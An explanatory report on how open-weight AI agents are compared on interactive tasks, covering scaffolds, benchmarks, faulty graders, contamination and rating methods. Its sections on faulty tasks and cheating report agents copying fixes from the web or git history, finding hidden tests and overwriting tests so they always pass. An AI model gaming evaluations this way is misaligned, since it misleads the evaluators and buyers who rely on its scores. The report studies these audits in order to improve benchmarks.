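# Comparing open-weight AI agents on interactive tasks

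## What is an open-weight agent, and what does an interactive task ask of it?

An open-weight AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, directed by a language model that anyone can download. A language model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The model can only produce text, so other software turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, opening a file or searching the web, and returns the results to the model. People compare these agents mostly to choose one for a job, but also because developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so it matters what the model can do.

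A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The largest current models have trillions of them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a licensed host controls, and users send it requests. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. Some companies control all of a customer's dealings with the helper, while others let the customer take it home. Anthropic, whose Claude models are closed, can detect and ban accounts that misuse them, but no developer can monitor copies of a model running on other people's machines in this way.

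### Open weights and open source

An open-weight release provides less than an open-source one. Open-source software comes with its human-readable code and a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. A file of weights is hardly readable and contains almost nothing about how the weights were produced. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, therefore requires more than weights. Armilla's *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models* summarises the standard as also requiring the training code and enough information about the data for others to study and reproduce the system.

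Few open releases meet this requirement. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable ones and found none that came with the required account of its data. One exception outside that group is OLMo, from the research institute AI2, which comes with its training data, training code and evaluation methods, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

Everyday usage doesn't always distinguish "open weight" from "open source". CBS News, for example, describes the Chinese model family Kimi as both. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps dated notes on new models, credits Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, with consistently calling Kimi K3 "open weight". The weights are enough for a tester to run and modify an agent, but not to find out whether the model saw the test tasks during training.

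### From model to agent

The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model. It gives the model its tools, keeps the history of the work and carries out the model's actions. The agent is the model and the scaffold together, so one model can be part of many different agents.

Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, describes such a combination. He ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in Claude Code, a scaffold that Anthropic built for its own models. A third company, Fireworks, hosted the model. He judged GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model that felt right as a general agent in such a scaffold. However, GLM-5.2 accepts only text, and when the scaffold or his project's documentation led to an image being sent, the session broke and he had to clear the history by hand. The agent failed even though the model and Claude Code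 were both working as designed.

### One run, step by step

An interactive task is one in which each action changes what the agent sees next. Repairing a program is a common example. Suppose an online shop's code includes a function that calculates order totals, and one of its tests fails. The agent has to fix the fault without breaking anything else.

1. The scaffold puts together the first input: some general instructions, a description of the tools (run a command, read a file, edit a file) and the task.
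2. The model replies with a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that asks for the tests to run. The scaffold runs them and adds the output to the history. Of 42 tests, 41 pass. In the other, an order of $60 with a 10 percent coupon should cost $54, and the function returns $60.
3. The model asks for the file that contains the function, and the scaffold supplies it. The code recognises coupons only in capital letters, whereas the test uses small ones.
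4. The model requests an edit that converts the coupon to capitals before the comparison. The scaffold changes the file.
5. The model asks for the tests again. All 42 pass.
6. The model writes a closing message with no tool call in it, and the scaffold ends the session.

The model retains nothing between steps, so the scaffold sends it the history so far at each step. If the history is longer than the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once, the scaffold shortens it first.

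Each attempt at a task is called a run, and the full record of its messages, actions and replies is its trajectory. The grader decides whether the run succeeded. For code, the grader is usually a program that runs further tests, often ones the agent never saw, but it can also be a person or another model. Each run has a budget of time, steps, tokens or money, and stops when the budget runs out, even if the task is unfinished. Z.ai's notes on its tests of *GLM 5* show how much these settings vary. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks about security flaws in real software, the agent had one run per task and 250 minutes for each. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, it had 10 minutes, and the grader was Google's model Gemini 3 Pro.

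Suppose that at step 3, instead of opening the file, the model guesses that the fault lies in rounding and edits a rounding function that the shop's tax code also uses. The next test run shows the old failure and three new ones in the tax code. The agent now has a harder problem, and its history contains a wrong diagnosis, which the model receives again at every later turn and may well build on. It might undo the edit, or it might use the rest of its budget on the tax code. A more careful agent would never meet these failures, so after a few steps two agents with the same assignment are in different situations. In an ordinary question-and-answer test, a wrong answer to the third question doesn't change the fourth.

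Small differences in accuracy at each step grow quickly over a long task. If a task takes *n* steps, each step goes right with probability *p* independently of the others, and no error can be repaired, then the chance of success is *pⁿ*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* reports that, according to Moonshot, an earlier Kimi model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. Two agents that are right 99 percent and 99.9 percent of the time at each step would be almost impossible to tell apart on a test of single questions, but over 200 steps the first would succeed in about 13 percent of runs and the second in about 82 percent.

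Real agents repair errors, and in long runs they have to. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* cites Moonshot's figures of more than 4,000 tool calls over more than twelve hours for a later model. Even if each step had a 99.9 percent chance of success, fewer than 2 runs in 100 would complete 4,000 steps without an error. An interactive task therefore depends heavily on abilities that a single question barely tests, such as deciding what to look at, noticing that something has gone wrong, going back, and knowing when to stop.

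### The main open-weight agents in December 2026

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo first among the American ones, both some months behind the best closed models. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a very large model cheaper to run.

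Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models. DeepSeek updated both models in its V4 series in 2026, V4 Flash (304 billion parameters) on 31 July and V4 Pro (1.7 trillion) in August. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 models range from 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop, to 2.4 trillion. MiniMax offers M3, with 428 billion parameters, and the phone maker Xiaomi has the MiMo family. Tencent released a preview of Hy4, with 770 billion parameters, in late August.

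In the United States, Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion parameters. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon built it to work in several scaffolds, including its own Kiro, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) names NVIDIA's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as rare American entries among the largest and best open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite are smaller. The main European developer is Mistral, in France.

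Licences vary considerably, even within a model family. Several developers use MIT or Apache 2.0, standard software licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use, while others write their own. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence but gave GLM-5.3 its own licence, with a condition described in Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.

| Model | Developer | Release of weights | Main terms | Source |
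|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November 2026 | Own licence. Companies that sell access to the model and take in over $20 million a year need an agreement with Moonshot; very large products must display the model's name | Metro Libre |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | MIT | Lambert |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Summer 2026 | Own licence. Providers with revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review | Xataka |
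| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Willison |
| Qwen 3.8-Max | Alibaba | Summer 2026 | Own licence, with limits on commercial use | RedMonk |
| Hy3 | Tencent | July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Willison |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | Own licence. Commercial use allowed within an acceptable-use policy | Business Standard |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 2025 | Apache 2.0 | AI Central |

Mistral releases some models under Apache 2.0, but IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) warns that others come under a licence that forbids supplying them commercially. A buyer therefore can't tell from a model's family what its licence allows.

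A model can be free to download and still be too large for most people to run. The weights of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, take up 1.56 terabytes, far too much for any home computer. Most users rent such models from a host instead, and Willison counted seven companies offering K3 on the day its weights came out.

Developers sell access to many of these models before publishing the weights. Subscribers got GLM-5.2 three days before its weights were published. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights twelve days later. RedMonk puts the usual delay at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often at a hundred days or more for American ones, though Amazon released Ergo's weights and its paid service at the same time. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported that GLM-5.4, Z.ai's newest model, went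 to paying subscribers in November 2026. The company says it will publish the weights after further work on security, but according to Xataka it has set no date, so for now GLM-5.4 is in practice a closed model. Anyone who tests a model before its weights are published is testing the developer's service, on hardware and settings the developer chose, and has no copy of the model to repeat the test on later.

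### Model, agent, or agent at a given cost

Some people who ask which of two open-weight agents is better want to know which model is better. To compare the models, a tester keeps the tasks, scaffold and budget the same and changes only the weights. An engineer who plans to write her own scaffold needs this comparison. A government office assessing the danger of a release needs it too, but must test with more than one scaffold, because people who download the weights will choose their own and changing the scaffold can change a score considerably.

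A company that wants a coding assistant by next week has less use for that result. It needs to know how the whole agent performs, with each model in the scaffold the company would install. If the best agent wins because of better tools and not a better model, the company doesn't need to know that, but a researcher who credited the model with the win would be wrong.

Agents also differ in price. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports Amazon's own figures for Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tasks. Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, and Kimi averaged 21.7 minutes and $1.58. Kimi was more accurate on a test called DeepSWE, at 77.9 percent against Ergo's 74.2. Which agent is better depends on what a failure costs. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the cost of a solved task. If the cost and accuracy figures describe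 comparable tasks, a solved task costs about $1.90 with Ergo and $2.03 with Kimi, and Ergo's cost advantage shrinks from 11 percent to 6. That advantage could easily vanish if a person has to find and clean up each failure.

Listed prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task. Ergo's are half of Kimi's for input and less than a third for output, yet the saving per task was only 11 percent. Agents can differ widely in how many tokens they use. In one early outside test that Xataka cites, GLM-5.4 used about 15 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 4 Neon and took 431 minutes to Gemini's 109. A firm that runs thousands of tasks a day through an agent has to measure the cost of finished work for itself. For a hobbyist with a single machine, the limit is memory, so a 27-billion-parameter Qwen that fits is more useful than a Kimi that is too large to run.

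## How do fixed sets of tasks score an agent?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for turning the results into a score. Because every agent gets the same tasks, people can compare agents that different teams tested months apart. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components for each task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of interactive tasks: a written instruction, a container (an isolated copy of a computer system, with the files and programs the task needs), a set of test programs, and a sample solution. The sample solution shows that the task is possible. The tester then adds a scaffold and sets limits on time, steps or tokens.

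### The parts of a benchmark

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 32 tasks in which an agent has to make a scientific program run faster. Each task starts with a working program in a container with a fixed number of processor cores and amount of memory. The instructions specify what the program must still compute, which files the agent may change and which part of the program's work is timed. The agent has eight hours, during which it can run a public test as often as it likes. The test reports whether the new program is correct and usually how fast it is. Afterwards, a hidden grader rebuilds the program and runs it on other inputs, which are often larger, so a change that helps only on the public inputs adds little to the score.

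The score for a task is

*r = C × max(0, 1 − T/B)*

where *B* is the original running time, *T* is the new one, and *C* is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. A correct program that runs twice as fast earns 0.5, one that runs four times as fast earns 0.75, and one that is no faster earns nothing. The agent's score is the average over the 32 tasks.

The scoring rule can determine which of two agents ranks higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra produced a correct program for all 32 tasks and Kimi K3 for only 28, so counting correct programs would give Terra 100 percent and Kimi 87.5. But Kimi's programs were faster, and under the benchmark's own rule it scored 42.5 percent to Terra's 37.9. Among the other open-weight models, GLM-5.3 scored 39.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 37.9. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest score, 67.4. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

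Most benchmarks simply pass or fail each run. If an agent passes *cᵢ* of its *nᵢ* runs at task *i*, and there are *N* tasks, the usual score is

*pass@1 = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ/nᵢ*

which estimates the probability that the agent solves a task in one attempt, averaged over tasks. The command on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard specifies five runs per task, so a task that the agent solves three times adds 0.6 to the sum. An agent that always solves half the tasks and one that solves every task half the time both score 50 percent. Measures such as pass^k, the probability that all of *k* attempts succeed, separate them.

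### Code repair: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and requests from 12 public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. The agent receives the original problem report and the code as it stood before a human programmer fixed it. When the agent finishes, the grader runs two sets of tests that the agent never saw. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other passes on the old code and is run again to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent's code must pass every test in both sets.

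OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from the older SWE-bench, which had many unfair tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500.

A score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't measure whether the new code is readable, whether the project's maintainers would accept it, or how well the agent works in languages other than Python. A repair that fails one of fifty tests scores zero, the same as no repair. The tests are also based on one programmer's solution, and an agent may find a different one. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, when the best score was 80.9 percent.

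### Terminal work: Terminal-Bench

A terminal is a window in which a user controls a computer by typing commands. In one Terminal-Bench task that Epoch AI quotes, the agent gets a file of measurements from a graphene sample. It must fit two peaks in the spectrum and write their positions, widths and heights to a file in a set format. Other tasks involve configuring networks, training models or recovering from software faults.

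Terminal-Bench has changed repeatedly since 2025. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives the history of its versions and the current leaderboard. The table adds two scores for GLM-5.2, one on version 2.1 from Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) and one on version 3.0 from the Terminal-Bench team.

| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change | An open-weight score | Source of score |
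|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release | – | – |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks | – | – |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired | GLM-5.2: 78% | Artificial Analysis |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New, harder set | GLM-5.2: 5.1% | Terminal-Bench |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, about 20 repaired | GLM-5.3: 41.8% | Snorkel AI |

On version 4.0, GLM-5.3 came ninth of 23 agents. It was 23 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, but ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released seven weeks before GLM-5.3. A September version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max scored 27 percent.

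The grader checks what the agent leaves behind, such as files, databases or a running program. It doesn't check whether the agent deleted something unrelated to the task, unless its author wrote a test for that. The headline percentage also leaves out cost. The full run cost $2,700 with GLM-5.3 and $600 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 58.2 percent.

### Customer service: tau-bench

In tau-bench, the agent works for an airline or a shop. A second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, a different flight. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the company's database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the grader compares the final state of the database with the correct one. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's replies for a particular piece of text.

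This makes grading easy and objective, since a booking is either in the database or not. But an agent could be rude, take forty messages to handle a simple request or give the customer false information, and still pass if the database ends up correct. The simulated customer can also cause scoring errors. If it leaves out its return flight, the agent may fail even though it made no mistake.

Later versions added new kinds of work. tau2-Bench Telecom covers technical support, where the agent and the customer must solve the problem together. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, GLM-5 scored 98 percent on it, so the test can barely separate better agents. The banking tasks in tau3 are much harder. Artificial Analysis measured GLM-5.2 at 27 percent on them, up 15 points from the model before it.

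### A simulated business: Vending-Bench 2

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers. Its score is the money it has at the end. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports $4,432 for GLM-5, the most of any open-weight model in that comparison, and $1,198 for Kimi K2.5. The companies that made these two models have since released stronger ones.

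This test has no list of correct answers and no maximum score, so it can still distinguish between agents that would all score 100 percent on an ordinary test. But dollars are harder to interpret than percentages. GLM-5 finished with 3.7 times as much money as Kimi, which doesn't make it 3.7 times as good at business. The ratio also changes if the starting cash is subtracted. If both began with $500, GLM-5 made 5.6 times as much profit. Early luck also compounds, because an agent that gets a good price in the first month has more to spend in the second.

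A bank balance doesn't show how the agent earned the money. An agent that lied to its suppliers and one that found cheaper suppliers could end the year with the same amount. Someone who wants to put an agent in charge of real purchases would have to read the trajectories.

### Faulty tasks and graders

All these scores can be wrong even if the tester adds up the passes correctly. Zhu and colleagues state two conditions for a sound benchmark. An agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test, and the grader should pass a run if and only if the agent solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven failed the first condition, seven failed the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results.

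Their clearest example is tau-bench. In 38 percent of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that sends only empty replies also leaves it unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks. That agent scored 38 percent, while one built on GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 35 percent.

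SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, had a worse fault. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files inside without the password. The agent could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100 percent without doing any of the jobs.

Faults in the tasks can also make agents look worse than they are. OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and 13 of its 46 browser tasks had broken because real websites had changed since its release. This lowered the score of the best open-source agent of the time by 28 points on those 46 tasks.

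Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, and applying it to a benchmark of cyber-attack tasks removed a 33-point overestimate. Others have adopted it. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for instance, the agent that does the work can't reach the final test data, and a separate agent computes the score. A checklist depends on people applying it well, but some checks are easy to automate. Before accepting a new task, the Terminal-Bench team now runs an agent that tries to cheat on it.

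Tests that are too strict are harder to catch, because a wrongly failed run looks like any other failure. OpenAI examined the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mention that name, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three separate bugs, but the instructions describe only one.

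That comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. An agent that solved all the others would score about 84 percent. The best published score, 80.9 percent, was already close to that limit, so the remaining failures revealed little about the agents.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from the company Scale AI, but later audited that set too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best agent had scored 80.3 percent. If only about 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score came from broken ones. An agent can pass some broken tasks because their tests are too weak,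 and others by guessing the hidden requirements or having seen the answer.

Scale has since released a second version, which has 642 validated tasks according to Morph, a company that tracks coding benchmarks. If all of these come from the original 731, Scale kept at least 160 of the tasks that OpenAI's engineers called broken, either after repairing them or because it disagreed that they were broken.

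Repairing faulty tasks helps, though it may change the scores more than the ranking. According to the Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes for version 2.1, 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had faults. Some relied on outside software that had changed, some gave agents too little time or memory, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query but tested for the output of a different system. Z.ai contributed to 11 of the repairs. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents before and after the repairs. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. A buyer using the faulty version would mostly have chosen the same agent, but would have underestimated what the agents could do.

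### Cheating

An agent can also pass by finding the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this reward hacking. Code-repair benchmarks are especially vulnerable because somebody has already published a fix for the bug.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor used a model to review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 57 percent of the runs, the agent found the fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9 percent, it found the fix in the project's git history, a log that included changes made after the bug report. In 63 percent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix.

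Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 percent to 73.0, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Opus 4.6 fell by less than a point. Some of the drop may come from losing documentation that any programmer would use, but that doesn't easily explain why some models lost much more than others.

Unlike the Terminal-Bench repairs, this change can reverse a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2 percent to Opus 4.6's 76.3 percent when agents could access the answers. Without that access, Composer 2.5 fell to 71.6 percent, behind Opus 4.6 at 76.1 percent.

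In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a pass as a violation only if the record showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating was relevant to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 had violations on 24 percent of the tasks compared, and the later Claude Fable 5 on 73 percent. The rate was lower for the next models, at 11 percent for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The newest models may be more honest, or the testers may have blocked access to the answers by then, since test conditions varied.

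It isn't always clear whether an agent cheated. When two of the researchers sorted 39 runs into honest passes, violations and other undeserved passes, they agreed on 31. Audits also define cheating differently. *OWE-Bench* (2026) includes attempts to cheat that failed or that the agent later reversed, whereas Luo and colleagues looked only at runs that passed, so the two audits' percentages aren't comparable.

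Both large audits concentrated on closed models, so they don't show how much the same tricks raise open-weight scores. Open-weight developers have met the problem too. Luo and colleagues cite reports from DeepSeek, whose agents looked for answers through unintended routes during training, and from the makers of MiMo, who use a dedicated agent to search for leaks. At another developer, Poolside, a model's SWE-Bench Pro score rose 20 percent over a weekend of training, to about 64 percent. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* traces the jump to an exploit. The company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that models could cheat on all four agent benchmarks it used. Poolside patched the benchmarks and checked its own runs before publishing scores, and found no significant cheating.

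Sometimes the people who build an agent cheat. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* describes one agent, OB-1, whose makers had hidden encrypted solutions inside it, and another that came with the tests for every task. The team removed both agents. It now requires the full trajectory of every passing run, uses a model to review each one, and gives a run no credit if the agent looked up the solution.

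Blocking one way to get the answer often isn't enough. Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and then tested them with new runs. In one, removing the fix from the git history stopped the original trick, but one of seven new attempts found a copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container. In another, three models had downloaded a description of a robot instead of reconstructing it. With the internet blocked, only one of nine attempts succeeded, so the task was still possible but much harder than the old scores suggested. After the final repairs, no agent reached the hidden material in any of the three tasks, but the sample is small and a more capable agent may find another way.

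Blocking the internet also makes a test less realistic. Terminal-Bench allows internet access but tells agents not to look for solutions, an instruction its team calls "surprisingly effective".

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran an even stricter audit in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They trusted a pass only if the grader gave the same result again, the agent had visibly worked out the answer, its closing message was true, and five repeated runs gave similar scores. Only 22.6 percent of 84 passes on a test of professional work and 42.2 percent of 180 on Terminal-Bench met all four conditions. The rejected passes weren't necessarily dishonest. The main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench was that repeated runs gave different results, which can happen even if the agent solved the task in four runs out of five.

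### Tasks seen in training

Language models learn from public text and code, which can include a benchmark's tasks and their solutions. This is called contamination. To look for it, OpenAI had a separate model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini recited one fix when given little more than the task's number.

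Contamination can raise a score substantially. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from the instructions alone. In one, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the instructions left out. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

Many benchmark makers mark their files with a canary string, an unusual piece of text that model developers can search for to filter those files out of their training data. This works only if developers look for the string, and it doesn't filter out copies of the solutions elsewhere on the web. Newer tasks reduce contamination for a while. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of it in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

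Keeping the tasks private is a stronger remedy, and it suits open-weight models well because a tester who runs the model herself never has to share the tasks. To test a closed model, she normally has to send them to its host and rely on a promise not to train on them. But outsiders can't check a private benchmark for the faults that auditors found in the public ones.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best agents solve nearly everything in it. Their scores then bunch together and no longer show real differences between the agents. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 scored 78 percent and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 78.4 percent. On version 3.0, GLM-5.2 scored 5.1 percent and Terra scored 20.8 percent. The two earlier scores came from different testers, which may account for part of the change, but the easier tasks clearly didn't show a large gap between the open-weight GLM-5.2 and the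 closed Terra.

Benchmarks usually deal with saturation by adding harder tasks and dropping easy ones. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed two tasks as saturated, meaning that every model in the latest generation of every family solved them five times out of five. It also gave agents eight hours for every task, so that fewer would fail by running out of time.

Each such change makes old scores harder to use. Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8 percent on version 3.0 and 44.5 percent on version 4.0. The team's version numbers now show what a tester has to redo. If the first number changes, the tester must rerun the agents. If only the second changes, the grader must mark the saved results again. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

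## How are agents ranked by comparing them with each other?

Many useful tasks, such as making a persuasive slide deck or a website that is pleasant to use, have no test that a program could run. For these, testers often give two agents the same task and have a person or an AI model pick the better result. A statistical model then turns thousands of these choices into a rating for each agent. Like Vending-Bench 2, this method needs no answer key and has no maximum score. But a rating only measures an agent relative to the others in the comparison.

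### From choices to ratings

Most leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each agent a strength *π*, a number above zero, and assumes that A beats B with probability *π_A / (π_A + π_B)*. Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale borrowed from chess, *R = 400 × log₁₀ π* plus a constant. The formula then becomes

*P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))*

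Two agents with equal ratings each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated agent's chance to 64 percent, and a lead of 400 points raises it to 91 percent.

Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. The model can compare two agents that have never played each other. If A beats B in 65 of 100 matches and B beats C in 60 of 100, A's odds of beating B are 1.86 to 1 and B's odds of beating C are 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies these to get A's odds of beating C, which are 2.79 to 1, or a 74 percent chance of winning. Adding the same number to every rating changes none of these predictions, so each leaderboard fixes its scale by giving one competitor a set rating.

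People often call the results Elo ratings, after the chess system that the scale comes from. In the original Elo method, however, the winner of each game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was a surprise. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the games and on how many points are at stake in each. Using the order makes sense for chess players, who improve or decline, but a published set of weights stays the same. A University of Michigan (2025) comparison of ranking methods found that Elo rankings depended heavily on the settings the user chose, whereas Bradley-Terry has no such settings. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous chatbot answers, started with Elo and later switched to Bradley-Terry, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025).

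GDPval-AA, a test of office work run by the company Artificial Analysis, uses these ratings. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis rated GLM-5.2 at 1524 on version 2 of the test. The table shows what that rating implies against three other models. Its last column estimates how many independent direct matches a tester would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

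| Opponent of GLM-5.2 | Opponent's rating | GLM-5.2's lead | Expected win rate | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1514 | 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 1418 | 106 | 65% | about 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1328 | 196 | 76% | about 30 |

Small leads take many matches to confirm because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the lead. If GLM-5.2 had led GPT-5.5 by 15 points instead of 10, its expected win rate would have been about 52 percent, and roughly 4,200 matches would have been enough.

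GDPval-AA can't provide 9,500 independent matches between two agents, because it has only 220 tasks and each agent does each task once. To reach 9,500, judges would have to compare each of the 220 pairs of results about 43 times, which would provide more information about the judges than about the agents. Matches against shared opponents add some information, but they reuse each agent's same 220 results. Measuring how much an agent's work varies would require running it on each task more than once.

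### Model judges: GDPval-AA

The tasks in GDPval-AA come from GDPval, which OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations. In one task, the agent acts as a sound technician for a touring band and draws a one-page stage plan. The plan must show every microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Many different plans would be acceptable, and no simple test could grade them.

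Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1. Every model works in the same scaffold, called Stirrup, which has tools for running commands and searching the web and a limit of 250 turns, and submits one or more files. For each match, the testers draw one judge from a panel of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the task, its reference files and both submissions, labelled A and B in random order. It decides which submission is better or calls a tie, which counts as half a win for each side. In early matches, each agent faces many different opponents, tasks and judges. Later matches mostly pair agents with similar ratings, because a match that either could win gives the most information.

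A win means that a judge, one of three models, preferred one set of files to another. Even if both submissions are unusable, one wins unless the judge calls a tie. The judges see documents as extracted text and images and can't open the files and use them, so a spreadsheet with an attractive layout and a broken formula may do better than it should. In version 2, Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1000, so GLM-5.2's rating of 1524 implies that the judges would prefer its work to the human baseline about 95 percent of the time. That percentage reflects the judges' preferences and doesn't show how often GLM-5.2 would do the job better than a professional.

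AA-Briefcase, another test from the same company, deals with part of this problem by adding checklists. Judges mark each submission against pass-or-fail requirements. Separately, they pick the better of two submissions on quality of analysis and on presentation. The testers turn the checklist results into artificial matches, where the agent that meets more requirements wins. The matches on requirements, analysis and presentation all count towards the final rating.

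Judges also have biases unrelated to the quality of the work. A judge may favour whichever submission it reads first. Randomising the order keeps this from helping any one agent, but it adds noise. A judge may also favour models from its own family, which is the reason for using a panel. Artificial Analysis checked a different panel for family bias on a separate legal benchmark and found it was minimal. But those judges marked one submission at a time against a checklist, which leaves less room for personal preference than choosing between two submissions.

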